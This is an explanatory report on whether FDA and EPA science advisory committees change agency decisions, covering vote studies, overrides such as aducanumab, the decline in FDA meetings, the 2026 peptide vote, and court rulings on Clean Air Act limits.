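The most direct attempt to estimate influence is *Federal Advisory Committees, Policy Expertise, and the Approval of Drugs* (Lavertu and Weimer, 2011), which used FDA decisions on drugs and medical devices from 1997 to 2006. The larger the share of committee members who voted yes, the more likely the FDA was to approve the product, and the sooner it did so after the meeting. Forrest and colleagues report that these results held after adjustment for other factors. The study's variables included media attention, the presence of interest groups, whether the drug was new, and which president was in office.

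The share of yes votes is a better measure than a count of majorities because it distinguishes a vote of 12 to 1 from one of 7 to 6. But the strength of the evidence affects both the vote and the decision. Suppose one drug halves the death rate in two large trials, 12 of 13 members vote yes, and the FDA approves it in six weeks. Another drug shrinks tumours in a single small trial, 7 of 13 members vote yes, and the FDA spends eight months deciding which patients should get it. The stronger vote goes with the faster approval, but this would happen even if no official had looked at either vote. To separate the effect of the vote from that of the evidence, Lavertu and Weimer would have needed to know how good the FDA thought each product was before the meeting.

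Another limit of their data is that it covers the FDA's choice to consult a committee only for products the agency eventually approved. Their results therefore cannot show whether officials tend to skip the committee when they plan to refuse a product.

Lopsided votes from those years are also harder to interpret because, until mid-2007, members voted aloud in turn and later voters knew how earlier ones had voted. The FDA then switched to simultaneous voting. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* covers 563 meetings from 1999 to 2016 and reports that the share of unanimous votes fell from about 45% to 26% after the switch. It attributes most of the fall to broader discussion before the vote, with members asking each other more questions and sharing the speaking time more equally. All the votes Lavertu and Weimer studied came before the switch, so some of their near-unanimous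 committees might have split under the current rules.

### Accuracy inside the committee

*Innovation Adoption by Committee* (Canen and Iaryczower, 2024) studies how often committees give the correct recommendation, which is yes for a safe and effective product and no for any other. It builds a mathematical model of how members learn during a meeting and fits it to transcripts and voting records from 2007 to 2020.

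In the model, each member holds a belief *p*, the probability that the product is safe and effective. Answers from the company and FDA staff move *p* up or down. After each answer, the members either continue the discussion or stop and vote. How high *p* must be for a yes depends on the member's preferences. If a member values correctly rejecting a bad product *e*ᵛ times as much as correctly approving a good one, he or she votes yes when

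ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) ≥ *v*

A member who values correct rejection three times as much therefore needs *p* to be at least 75%.

Canen and Iaryczower used a machine-learning program, which drew on members' explanations of their votes, to score what presenters said as evidence for or against approval. They then estimated how informative the answers were and what preferences would best explain the members' votes.

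Seven of the 15 committees had an estimated chance of more than 80% of reaching a correct recommendation, while four had a chance of less than 50%. The low estimates were almost entirely due to members' preferences, as when a committee is so wary of one kind of error that it often makes the other. Cutting the time for discussion generally made recommendations much less accurate.

These results measure the committee's accuracy, not its effect on the FDA's final decision, which the model doesn't include. A committee could be right every time and change nothing because the agency's staff were right too, or it could be wrong and still persuade the agency. The accuracy figures also depend on the model, where product quality is inferred from what presenters said, not from what later happened to patients.

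The study does support one part of the case for persuasion. Members made better judgments about products after discussion than they would have from the documents alone, so a meeting can produce something worth considering. But it is unclear how much of it is new to the FDA's staff, who supplied some of the answers.

### The case for real influence

The best statistical evidence that votes affect the FDA is that its decisions and their timing vary with the margin. In Ma and colleagues' sample, the median time from meeting to approval was 140 days when at least two-thirds of members voted yes, 191 days when between one-third and two-thirds did, and 699 days when fewer did. The last figure comes from at most two drugs, because the FDA approved only two of the 14 that committees had opposed, but Lavertu and Weimer found the same general pattern. Zhang and colleagues found that the FDA was less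 likely to follow closely split votes. If officials had made up their minds before the meeting, one might expect the margin to make no difference.

The strength of the evidence could explain both patterns here too. Weak evidence leaves the FDA with more to resolve before it can approve a drug, which takes time. The pattern in split votes could arise even if the committee had no influence on the agency. If the two judged the same data independently, they would nearly always agree when the data were clear. When the data were ambiguous, each verdict would be close to random, so they would agree only about half the time. The agency would then appear to follow emphatic votes and ignore narrow ones.

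Comparing drugs that barely won the committee's vote with drugs that barely lost would give stronger evidence than agreement alone. A drug that wins by 7 to 6 probably has about the same quality of evidence as one that loses by 6 to 7. If the FDA approved many more of the narrow winners, the majority vote itself would probably be the cause. Statisticians call this comparison a regression discontinuity design.

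No study of FDA committees seems to have compared decisions after narrowly favorable votes with decisions after narrowly unfavorable ones, and close votes are scarce. Only 8 of the 63 votes in Ma and colleagues' study fell between one-third and two-thirds support. The comparison would also miss some kinds of influence. An official who listened carefully to the discussion might treat 7 to 6 and 6 to 7 as the same advice, so the comparison would find no effect even if the discussion had changed the decision.

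The committees probably change some decisions. The three cancer approvals of 2024 are hard to explain by shared evidence alone, because the staff and the committee seem to have read the evidence differently. But the agreement rates do not show how common such cases are.

### What a convincing test would require

Researchers would first need a record of the agency's view from before it received the advice. The FDA posts briefing papers at least 48 hours before a meeting, so researchers could ask readers who do not know the vote or the outcome to rate how favourable each paper is. They could then count how often the FDA followed the committee when the committee disagreed with the staff.

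However, briefing papers are an imperfect record. According to Citeline's *Point-Counterpoint*, Richard Pazdur, as head of the FDA's oncology centre, wanted oncology meetings to use a single document written jointly with the company, which could hide the staff's own views.

The staff may also disagree with each other or with their managers. *Disagreements Within the US Food and Drug Administration Regarding Approval* counted 155 internal disputes over new drugs, 12 of them about whether to approve the drug at all. Forrest and colleagues recount how the head of the FDA's drug centre approved eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, in 2016 despite objections from her own reviewers and a negative committee vote. Researchers would therefore want to know what the final decision-maker thought before receiving the committee's advice, but the briefing papers may not include this.

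They would also need to know what happens when no committee meets. Suppose Agency B would have changed its decision in 5 of its 32 disputed cases anyway, because the companies sent in better data. The advice then changed 15 decisions, not 20. Forrest and colleagues call for studies that imitate a randomised experiment. The 2007 change in voting rules is one possible basis for such a study, since it altered how committees voted without altering the drugs. But Congress also tightened the limits on advisers with conflicts of interest that year, so simply comparing the years before and after would not separate the effects of the two changes.

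A real lottery would give clearer evidence. Whenever officials were unsure whether to call a committee meeting on an application, they could write down a provisional decision, then send a random half of these applications to a committee. Researchers would compare how often the final decision differed from the provisional one in each half. Comparing only approval rates could miss the effect of the advice, because it could lead officials to change as many refusals to approvals as approvals to refusals.

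Any of these designs would need many meetings. Chaudhry and colleagues found 88 usable drug votes in five years. If the staff and the committee disagreed in a fifth of them, researchers would have about 18 informative cases. If the FDA followed the committee in half of those, the margin of error on that rate would be about 23 percentage points either way. Halving the margin would take four times as many meetings, or about 20 years of votes at that pace.

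## What happens when the FDA overrules its advisers or stops asking them?

The FDA may follow its committees because they persuade it, but also because rejecting their advice would harm it. The best-known account of that harm concerns reputation. Daniel Carpenter's *Reputation and Power*, a 2010 history of American drug regulation, argues that the FDA's image of competence and vigilance has been the main source of its power and also a limit on it. For example, Carpenter said in a 2010 interview with Pharmaceutical Executive, *Science and Politics at the FDA*, that companies abandon promising compounds because they expect the FDA to refuse them. He defines a reputation as the beliefs an audience holds about an organisation. The FDA has many audiences, as he stresses, and an approval that delights a patients' group may dismay statisticians.

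Committees can protect this reputation by endorsing difficult decisions. In March 2020 the FDA authorised hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19 without consulting a committee, and many people suspected political pressure. That December it consulted a committee on the first COVID-19 vaccines, and Daval and Kesselheim think this helped the public accept them.

Susan Moffitt, a political scientist at Brown University, puts more weight on publicity. Two committee meetings on the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) led to the first reports in the popular press linking it to heart problems, before it left the market in 2004. Moffitt also found that new drugs approved from 1986 to 2009 had fewer safety problems after approval if a committee with few or no conflicts of interest had reviewed them. A public meeting may therefore expose a weakness that officials would have preferred to handle quietly.

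### The override rule

The reputational account implies a simple rule. Let *G* be what the agency gains from its preferred decision compared with the one its advisers want. Let *C* be the cost of rejecting the advice, including lost credibility, a greater risk of losing in court and political trouble. The agency overrides its advisers when

*G* > *C*

*C* should be larger after a unanimous vote on a famous drug than after a 5 to 4 vote on an obscure one. But nobody can measure *C* or *G* directly, so it is too easy to explain any override afterwards by saying that *G* must have been larger. The rule is informative only when we can estimate *C* in advance.

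The same reasoning applies to the decision whether to hold a meeting. If the committee opposes what the agency wants, the agency loses *C* by overriding it or *G* by giving way, and will choose the smaller loss. If the committee agrees, the agency gains an endorsement. Suppose *G* is 10 and an endorsement is worth 2.

| Chance the committee opposes the agency | Cost of an override | Expected loss from opposition | Expected gain from endorsement | Net value of asking |
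|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 0.6 | 1.8 | +1.2 |
| 50% | 6 | 3.0 | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| 50% | 9 | 4.5 | 1.0 | −3.5 |

These numbers are invented, and they leave out the cost of the meeting and anything the agency might learn from it. An agency that wants to be corrected would value the meeting more. Still, the last row suggests that if an agency is free not to ask, making overrides more painful gives it a stronger reason to avoid the meeting.

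### Aducanumab

Aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug sold as Aduhelm, is a good test of the rule because it was easy to predict that overruling the committee would hurt the agency. In November 2020, no member of the FDA's committee on nervous-system drugs endorsed the evidence for it. The FDA still granted it accelerated approval in June 2021, after telling the committee it was not considering that route.

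Daval and Kesselheim describe the outcry from medical, legal and public health experts as unprecedented in the FDA's history. They say the episode also cast doubt on the agency's decisions about other Alzheimer's drugs. Unusually, the FDA published a reply to the committee's concerns. Craven (2022) reports in *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval decreased* that Daval and colleagues recommended this "response and rebuttal" as a model, because the agency rarely explains why it has approved a drug against its advisers' vote.

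The approval is compatible with the rule, since officials may have seen a large benefit in offering something to patients with few options. KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs* describes an agency caught between its evaluation of the drug and pressure from industry and desperate patients. Officials may also have underestimated the reaction. Either way, the FDA approved the drug without a single supporting vote from its advisers, and most of the negative consequences came after it had made its decision.

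Aducanumab would probably have done badly on the US market even without a committee vote, because doctors and insurers could read the trials for themselves and a drug with weak evidence is hard to sell. The FDA's decision to overrule its advisers explains the anger at the agency better than it explains the drug's poor performance on the market. The vote, held seven months before the approval, gave critics a public record that experts chosen by the FDA had found the evidence inadequate.

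Overriding a committee does not always cause a scandal. Craven lists ten new drugs that the FDA approved between 2010 and 2021 after negative votes. (The earlier count of 20 also includes new versions of older drugs, such as the opioid Zohydro.) Daval and Kesselheim say the approvals of aducanumab, eteplirsen and flibanserin caused substantial public controversy. Others on Craven's list, such as the lung drug roflumilast, are much less notorious.

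When the FDA approved eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, in 2016, it rejected its committee's advice more directly than it later did with aducanumab. The eteplirsen committee did vote on the central question for accelerated approval, whether the drug produced enough of a missing muscle protein to make a benefit reasonably likely, and members said no by 8 to 5. They also voted 7 to 3, with three abstentions, that the clinical results did not show the drug worked. Yet aducanumab's approval caused the greater outcry. This may be because the committee vote on aducanumab was more lopsided, but Alzheimer's disease is also far more common than Duchenne, so many more people had a stake in the decision.

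### The decline in meetings

The FDA's drug committees met 50 times in 2012 and 18 times in 2021. The share of newly approved drugs that had gone to a committee fell even more steeply.

| Year of approval | Share a committee reviewed first |
|---|---|
| 1998 | 40% |
| 1999 | 52% |
| 2000 to June 2006 | 24% |
| 2010 | 55% |
| 2011 | 59% |
| 2012–2016 | 34% |
| 2017–2021 | 10% |
| 2021 alone | 6% |

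The figures through 2006 come from Public Citizen's letter, as reported by Daval and Kesselheim, and the rest come from Daval and Kesselheim's own data. The two teams may have defined a new drug slightly differently, but the early figures show that 2010 is a high starting point, since the share had been much lower a few years before.

The high shares of 2010 and 2011 came soon after a change in the law. After the Vioxx withdrawal, the Institute of Medicine recommended that committees review every drug with a new active ingredient, either before approval or soon after it. Congress passed a less strict law in 2007, which required the FDA to send such drugs to a committee or summarise its reasons for not doing so in its decision letter to the company. The share later collapsed, although this requirement remained in force. When the FDA refused a drug, the letter was not public, so few people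 could read the explanation.

Committees had reviewed 12 of the 22 new drugs the FDA approved in 2010 but only 3 of the 50 it approved in 2021, so growth in approvals does not account for the decline. The pandemic may partly explain the low figures for 2020 and 2021, although most of the drop came earlier and video meetings are easier to arrange than meetings in person.

None of this proves that officials were avoiding opposition. They may have had more confidence in their own expertise or thought that most applications were easy. The share also recovered to about a fifth in 2023, by Arnold Ventures' count. But by June 2024, when the FDA invited comments on how to improve its committees, its drug centre had "all but stopped" holding meetings, according to McCaughan's *US FDA Wants Advice About Advisory Committees*.

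### The FDA's case against meetings

The FDA held 38 committee meetings across all products in 2024 and 14 in 2025, according to *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings* (Lawrence, 2026). Meetings on drugs fell by 72%.

In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug centre, said the agency "would like to get away" from committee meetings on individual drugs. "I don't think they're needed," he said. He argued that the meetings took a lot of work and had mainly been useful for showing the public how the FDA reasoned. He thought they were now redundant because the agency had just begun publishing the letters it sends to companies when it refuses their products. He wanted committees to spend their time on general questions, such as what trials of Duchenne drugs should measure.

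BioSpace's *FDA Flip-Flops on Scrapping Adcomms* reported that, within days, Tidmarsh insisted he had "never said" the FDA would abandon the meetings. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the FDA's parent department, said the agency would decide case by case.

Publishing rejection letters makes the FDA more transparent, and several of Tidmarsh's critics praised it, but the letters come after the decision. Peter Lurie, a former FDA official who runs a consumer group, pointed out that outsiders learn at a meeting what the agency is considering while they can still influence the decision. Holly Fernandez Lynch, a bioethicist, added that experts may ask questions that neither the company nor the FDA has thought of. The letters also cover only refusals, so they would not expose weak evidence behind an approval like aducanumab's.

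Tidmarsh's preference for general questions is more persuasive, because it would address the problem that advice on trial design comes too late. But the FDA had already cut back on such discussions. Daval and Kesselheim found that the decline in meetings from 2010 to 2021 was concentrated in meetings with votes on new drugs and meetings with no vote on a regulatory action, which include discussions of trial design.

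Other officials gave further reasons. At a press briefing in March 2026, an anonymous FDA official called the committees slow and costly, and said that members "do not do their homework". An HHS spokesman mentioned members who had received waivers to take part despite financial conflicts. Such waivers are rare. GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026) found only one waiver across 17 meetings on opioids between 2018 and 2025, to which the FDA invited an average of 29 members. GAO also noted that the FDA was more than 13 years late in finalising legally required guidance on conflicts. The FDA could have finished that guidance if conflicts were its main worry.

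The cost to companies is harder to judge. HHS said industry leaders had complained about it, but several companies publicly asked for meetings. Sydnexis, which was developing a treatment for short-sightedness, told Lawrence that the FDA had asked it in July 2025 to prepare for a September meeting. The FDA cancelled the meeting in August, after the company had spent millions on preparations, and declined to approve the treatment in October.

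The cancelled meetings don't establish that the FDA feared losing a vote, though they look like avoidance. The agency also called off a 2025 meeting on deramiocel, the Duchenne cell therapy, shortly before refusing to approve it. When a committee did consider the therapy a year later, it agreed with the FDA's reviewers. Part of the decline in meetings also has a practical explanation, because in April 2025 HHS fired most of the staff who knew how to organise them.

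The attitudes of the people in charge probably mattered as well. The drug centre had five directors in 2025, and officials told Lawrence that the first two supported committees, Tidmarsh opposed them, Richard Pazdur supported them and Tracy Beth Høeg was sceptical. The law barely changed during this time. Marty Makary was commissioner during the decline, though in 2022 he had called the FDA's decision to skip its vaccine committee "a slap in the face to science".

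### Hand-picked expert panels

Makary still sought outside advice, holding public "expert panels" on subjects that interested him, including antidepressants in pregnancy and hormone therapy for menopause. He chose the 12 experts for the July 2025 hormone panel, according to *The FDA Commissioner Is Missing the Point of Advisory Committees* (Zuckerman, 2025). He already wanted to remove the boxed warning on hormone therapy, the most prominent kind of safety warning on a drug's label. Diana Zuckerman, who attended, told KFF Health News that the public had no chance to review or comment on the materials.

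In November 2025, HHS officials announced that the warnings would be removed. Makary said the change was "based on" the panel, but he had chosen both the panel's members and the policy.

Daval and Kesselheim questioned whether such panels were legal, as Craven (2026), in *Experts argue recent FDA expert panels may violate FACA requirements*, reported. Their argument depends on what counts as a committee under the Federal Advisory Committee Act:

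1. The Act's rules on openness apply when an agency seeks advice from an outside group.
2. A federal appeals court held in 1993 that the Act covers people who give advice "as a group, and not as a collection of individuals".
3. The FDA's panellists gave short talks one after another and did not vote or deliberate on a common question. The FDA's website said that individuals on a panel might offer recommendations, wording that may have been meant to keep the panels outside the Act.
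4. Daval and Kesselheim think that a court could look past the format, because the FDA uses the panels to gain the legitimacy of a real committee.

The third step makes the fourth much harder. FDA officials told GAO that the panels differ from advisory committees and that the Federal Advisory Committee Act does not apply to them. That defence is stronger the less the panellists act as a group, though this may make their advice less useful.

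Daval and Kesselheim also argue, without relying on the panels, that the FDA cannot simply stop convening committees on new drugs, because the law requires them to meet regularly and at appropriate intervals. A court could perhaps order some minimum number of meetings, though "appropriate" leaves the agency plenty of room to decide how often they meet.

Genevieve Kanter, the health policy researcher, agreed that the panels were probably unlawful but doubted that anyone had enough to gain from suing. A successful lawsuit might force the FDA to screen panellists for conflicts of interest and publish more documents, but the agency could still use panels to justify decisions it had already made. If Kanter is right, the threat of litigation adds little to *C*.

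### The peptide vote and the end of 2026

The FDA had less freedom to avoid a meeting on peptides, short chains of amino acids that wellness clinics sell for purposes ranging from healing wounds to losing weight. Federal law requires the government to consult an advisory committee before it issues rules on drug compounding, in which pharmacies make medicines for individual patients. But the government could still choose the committee's members.

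On 23 and 24 July 2026 the committee considered whether to add seven peptides to the list of ingredients that pharmacies may use. The FDA's scientists had recommended against all seven, but the committee backed six, as RAPS's *FDA advisory committee backs two more peptides, rejects one for compounding list* reported. One of the six was BPC-157, which some people take for ulcerative colitis. FDA staff had found only one trial of its effectiveness for that disease, reported in a meeting abstract, in which 46 people received it as an enema.

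*An FDA Committee Just Voted in Favor of Peptides* (Semuels, 2026) reports that many of the voting members advised or worked for companies that could profit from peptides. FDA staff had raised concerns about conflicts of interest before the meeting, Al-Faruque reported. Still, several members thought pharmacies would be safer than the unregulated sellers patients had turned to after the FDA restricted these peptides in 2023.

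On 28 October HHS, the FDA's parent department, announced that it did not intend to act against pharmacies or doctors who made the six peptides, provided they met certain conditions, including individual prescriptions and quality testing. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., signed the notice, and his office issued it (Steinzor, 2026, *5 Things to Know About HHS's Interim Peptide Compounding Policy*). For other ingredients, the FDA had issued the equivalent policy itself. Its formal rulemaking on the peptides was still under way, so the agency had neither accepted nor rejected the committee's advice.

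Since Kennedy already favoured wider access, the vote probably did not change his mind, but it may have made his decision politically easier to defend. He could point to a panel of advisers who also disagreed with the FDA's scientists, instead of overruling them on his own authority.

That benefit depends on whether people regard the committee as independent. The Partnership for Safe Medicines, an advocacy group, has petitioned the FDA to disregard the vote, arguing that the government violated the Federal Advisory Committee Act and an ethics law when it formed the new committee. Similar doubts could spread to other panels. Three FDA officials told Lawrence that the White House must now approve new committee members, a process that career staff used to handle. Zuckerman asked what the point of a meeting would be if officials had already made their decision and filled the committee with people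 who agreed with it.

The FDA's public position has nevertheless moved back towards its committees. Makary resigned in May 2026, around when meetings on individual drugs resumed. On 30 September the FDA (2026) announced a nationwide search for new members and called the committees "a cornerstone" of its regulatory process. Kyle Diamantas, the acting commissioner who launched the search, resigned effective 4 December, and HHS named Sara Brenner to replace him (Bascom and Cooper, 2026, *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*). The compounding committee was due to consider five more peptides in February 2027.

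## Have the EPA's science advisers changed its rules?

The FDA seldom has to explain why it rejected its advisers' recommendations. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) may ignore its Science Advisory Board without giving a reason. But the Clean Air Act requires the EPA to publish its reasons if it departs in an important way from the advice of the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee, and opponents can challenge those reasons in court.

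Comparing the two bodies should give some idea of what a duty to explain adds, although only a handful of cases on each side are well documented. In those cases, the duty improved the EPA's reasons more reliably than it changed its decisions. The duty may have mattered most in a case where the agency had followed the advice and later regretted it.

### What the law gives each body

The EPA must show its Science Advisory Board any standard or regulation it proposes, along with the science behind it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA's) Science Advisory Board (SAB)* (2025). The Board may then comment on whether that science is adequate. Unlike an FDA panel, it can take up a proposal that officials would rather not discuss. But most requests for its advice come from the EPA, so its agenda changes with the president. During the first Trump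 administration it wrote about methods for weighing costs and benefits, and under President Biden it wrote about cumulative exposure to pollution.

Some congressional committees may also ask the Board for advice, and Congress intended the Board to be able to answer without the EPA administrator's permission. But the requests go first to a staff office inside the administrator's office. GAO recommended in 2015 that the EPA document how it decides which of Congress's questions the Board should take up, and the EPA did not do so.

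The Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee (the Committee) has a narrower job. The EPA administrator appoints its seven members, who review the national limits on six common air pollutants every five years and recommend changes. Each pollutant has a primary limit, which protects health, and a secondary limit, which protects crops, forests, visibility and other parts of public welfare as defined in the Act. When the EPA proposes a limit, and again when it issues the final rule, it must summarise the Committee's advice and explain any important difference between the rule and that advice. Legal challenges to the rule go to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

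### The fracking report

The Board's clearest success concerned hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, in which companies pump fluid underground at high pressure to release oil and gas. In June 2015 the EPA published a draft assessment of how fracking affects drinking water. It described several ways fracking could contaminate supplies, such as spills and leaking wells. But the headlines were based on one sentence, in which the agency said it had not found evidence of "widespread, systemic impacts".

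The Board finished its review in August 2016 and told the EPA that the agency had not supported this sentence with numbers. Four of the review panel's 30 members dissented because they thought the sentence was accurate. In December 2016 the EPA published the final assessment without the sentence. It concluded instead that fracking can affect drinking water in some circumstances, and that the data were too patchy to estimate how often this happens nationally.

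The Board seems to have persuaded the EPA. The EPA took a public position, the Board made a specific objection, and the EPA changed the sentence, giving much the same reason as the Board. But the Board may instead have settled an argument inside the agency. APM Reports, an American public-radio investigations team, reported in late 2016 that officials had added the disputed phrase only weeks before releasing the draft. If that is right, some of the EPA's own scientists probably needed little persuading.

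The assessment was also a scientific report and not a rule, so no company had to drill differently because of it.

### Four proposals the Board criticised

The Board had less success with rules. On 31 December 2019 it posted draft reviews that found serious scientific weaknesses in four of the Trump administration's proposals. That administration had by then appointed most of the Board's members, so it is hard to dismiss the criticism as partisan.

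| Proposal | The Board's main objection | What the EPA did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect fewer streams and wetlands under the Clean Water Act | It ignored established science on how waters connect | Issued the rule in January 2020 | A federal court in Arizona struck it down in August 2021 |
| Freeze efficiency and emission standards for cars | The model of car sales and scrappage had serious flaws | Issued a softer version in March 2020, tightening standards by 1.5% a year | The EPA adopted stricter emission limits in December 2021 |
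| Restrict the use of studies whose underlying data are not public | The EPA had not shown that the restriction would improve its science | Issued a softer version in January 2021 | A federal court in Montana struck it down in February 2021 |
| Withdraw the legal finding behind limits on mercury from power plants | The estimate of mercury's harm was too narrow and out of date | Withdrew the finding in April 2020 but kept the limits | The EPA restored the finding in 2023 |

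The EPA went ahead with all four. It softened two of them, but states, companies and many members of the public had also objected. Since the EPA did not have to answer the Board point by point, it is hard to tell whose objections mattered. The administrator announced the water rule about five weeks before the Board completed its letter, although officials had already seen the draft.

None of the four rules lasted long, but the Board had little to do with that. Joe Biden won the 2020 election, and his appointees reversed the car and mercury decisions. The Montana judge objected to the EPA's legal authority for the data rule and to how quickly it took effect, and by then the EPA no longer wanted to defend it. If Biden had lost, most of these rules might have survived despite the Board's criticism.

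### The Committee's record

The table below covers five decisions on primary limits. Fine particles, often called soot, are specks no more than 2.5 micrometres across. Regulators measure their yearly average in micrograms per cubic metre of air (µg/m³). Regulators measure ozone, the main ingredient of smog, over eight hours in parts per million (ppm).

| Decision | Level advised | Level set | The EPA's main reason | The court's answer |
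|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine particles, 2006 | 13–14 µg/m³ | 15 (no change) | Only studies of long-term exposure should guide a yearly limit | 2009: reasons inadequate; EPA must reconsider, limit stays meanwhile |
| Ozone, 2008 | 0.060–0.070 ppm | 0.075 (was 0.08) | Evidence of harm is too uncertain at lower levels | 2013: accepted |
| Ozone, 2015 | 0.060–0.070 ppm, preferably below 0.070 | 0.070 (was 0.075) | 0.070 protects the public well enough | 2019: accepted |
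| Fine particles, 2020 | Split over whether to keep 12 µg/m³ | 12 (no change) | Studies finding harm at lower levels are too uncertain | None; the case has been on hold since 2021 |
| Fine particles, 2024 | Majority 8–10 µg/m³, minority 10–11 | 9 (was 12) | The limit should sit below the lowest average in the key studies | 2026: accepted |

An agency can partly follow advice on a numerical limit, which it can't do with a yes-or-no vote on a drug. In 2008 the EPA set its ozone limit above the Committee's recommended range, but still moved about two-thirds of the way from the old limit to the top of that range. Rounding had made the old limit of 0.08 ppm effectively 0.084 ppm, so the EPA closed 0.009 ppm of a 0.014 ppm gap. A simple count would record this decision as a disagreement.

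As with the FDA, a rule's moving closer to the advice does not prove that the advice caused the change. EPA staff write a long policy paper before each decision, and the Committee reviews the drafts, so some of the Committee's influence may be hidden in those papers.

### Why the EPA lost on soot

The EPA began its review of the soot limits in 1997 and finished it only after environmental groups sued over the missed deadline. It proposed to keep the yearly limit at 15. The Committee objected, as did medical and public health groups, and their recommended limits ranged from 12 to 14. State and local air regulators also told the EPA to follow the Committee, as their association recounted in EM's *EPA to Think Again* (2009).

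The EPA and the Committee disagreed over which studies should inform the yearly limit. Some studies followed people exposed to soot for years, while others examined the days after pollution rose. The EPA used only the long-term studies to set the yearly limit and reserved the short-term ones for its daily limit. The Committee pointed out that short-term studies in eight Canadian cities, Phoenix and Santa Clara County, California, had found harm where the yearly average was already below 15. It inferred that a yearly limit of 15 did not protect people there.

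In *American Farm Bureau Federation v. EPA*, the D.C. Circuit (2009) found that the EPA had not adequately explained why it rejected this argument. The agency had said it did not dispute the Committee's account of the studies but thought it "more appropriate" to use them for the daily limit. It had also claimed that its approach was consistent with the Committee's advice, but the judges disagreed because the Committee had directly opposed keeping the yearly limit at 15. The EPA had also used short-term studies to set the yearly limit in 1997, and it did not properly explain why it no longer would.

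The Committee sent the EPA its last letter on the subject on 29 September 2006, shortly after the administrator had signed the rule. The court refused to consider the letter because it was not in the record when he made his decision.

The ruling sent the matter back to the EPA but left the limit of 15 in force, since cancelling a weak limit would have left people with less protection. The agency adopted a limit of 12 in December 2012, six years after the original decision. By then it had newer studies and a different president had appointed its leaders, so the ruling was probably only part of the reason.

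It is also uncertain how much the EPA's special duty to answer the Committee contributed to its defeat. Any federal agency must give rational explanations for its rules. The judges also faulted the EPA's treatment of illness caused by long-term exposure, and they relied on the staff's analysis, which the Act does not specifically require the EPA to answer. Legal Planet's *The importance of outside advisors and career staff* (2009) observed that both outside advisers and career staff can influence courts even after political officials have overruled them. The states and environmental groups might have won without the duty, though the EPA's failure to answer the Committee made their case much easier to argue.

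### Science advice and policy advice

The Committee's case on ozone in 2008 looked stronger. A panel of 23 scientists unanimously recommended a limit between 0.060 and 0.070 ppm, and the Committee later wrote that "overwhelming scientific evidence" supported a limit no higher than 0.070 ppm. The EPA chose 0.075 ppm, and the court allowed that limit.

The EPA based its explanation on the weakness of the evidence at low ozone concentrations. The most direct evidence came from two laboratory studies by William Adams, who exposed 30 healthy people to ozone in each. He tested 0.08 ppm and 0.06 ppm but nothing in between. At 0.06 ppm, at most six people lost 10% or more of their lung function, a loss that the EPA considered harmful to people with asthma. The agency thought this was too few to justify a national limit. It also doubted whether studies of whole populations could separate the effects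 of low levels of ozone from those of other pollutants.

The Committee's own records helped the EPA, because an agency can quote individual advisers' written doubts against the group's recommendation. One adviser had called the number of data points in the Adams studies "pitiful", and another had warned that the changes at 0.06 might be normal variation.

Even so, the EPA came close to losing. In *State of Mississippi v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2013), the D.C. Circuit said that the EPA must give a scientific reason for rejecting its advisers' scientific findings, and that the court will check whether the evidence supports that reason. The court will defer to any rational explanation when the EPA accepts the science but wants a different margin of safety, because that is a policy choice.

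If the Committee writes that people with asthma are likely to suffer attacks at 0.070 ppm, the EPA must either show why the evidence doesn't support that conclusion or accept it and explain why a higher limit is still good enough. But if the Committee writes only that 0.070 ppm would be suitably cautious, the EPA may reply that it prefers to be a little less cautious.

The Committee never said whether it had chosen 0.070 because harm was likely at that level or because that level left a sensible margin, and the judges could not tell. It had said it was certain that ozone caused harm at the old limit, but it had also acknowledged uncertainty about what level would be fully protective. The court gave the EPA the benefit of the doubt. The judges said the EPA's general remarks about uncertainty would have been unacceptable if the Committee had clearly found that harm was likely at 0.070.

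The Committee gave much clearer advice before the 2015 decision. It said that the science supported a range of 0.060 to 0.070, and that the choice within the range was a matter of policy. It then offered "policy advice" to go below 0.070, because there was "substantial scientific certainty of a variety of adverse effects" at that level. Despite this clearer advice, the EPA set the limit at 0.070, the top of the range.

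Environmental groups argued that the agency had failed to answer a scientific finding of harm. The D.C. Circuit replied in *Murray Energy Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2019) that the Committee itself had labelled the recommendation as policy, and that 0.070 was within the Committee's scientific range. The court also accepted a change in what the EPA counted as harm. In 2008 the agency had said that a 10% loss of lung function should count as harmful for sensitive people. In 2015 it followed guidelines from the American Thoracic Society, a medical association, and looked for a temporary loss of lung function combined with symptoms such as coughing.

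This part of the ruling is a little hard to reconcile with the 2013 ruling, which suggested that the EPA must respond to a finding of likely harm at 0.070. The best defence is that the EPA did respond. It estimated that the new limit would protect 96% to more than 99% of children in the cities it studied from repeated exposure to worrying levels of ozone. The challengers pointed to data suggesting that 18,000 children would still face repeated exposures at or above 0.070 in the worst place and year, but the court held that the law does not require zero risk.

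The two rulings make it harder for the EPA to reject scientific advice than policy advice. This gives advisers who want a stricter limit an incentive to present their views about acceptable risk as findings of fact. In 2014 the Committee openly distinguished its scientific advice from its policy advice, and that made its advice easier to reject.

### Crops, forests and visibility

The EPA did worse in court on secondary limits. It departed from the Committee's advice on them in 2006, 2008 and 2015, and each time judges sent back at least part of its decision. For ozone, however, the agency kept much the same policy afterwards.

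The Committee wanted an ozone limit designed for plants because they are harmed by exposure that builds up over a growing season, whereas a few hours of high ozone can hurt people. In 2008 the EPA agreed that a seasonal measure made more biological sense, but it still made the secondary limit identical to the primary one. To justify this, it compared the primary limit with a seasonal limit of 21 ppm-hours, a unit that combines concentration and time, although the Committee had advised no more than 15. The court objected that the EPA had never said 21 was the right level of protection or explained why it had ignored the stricter options.

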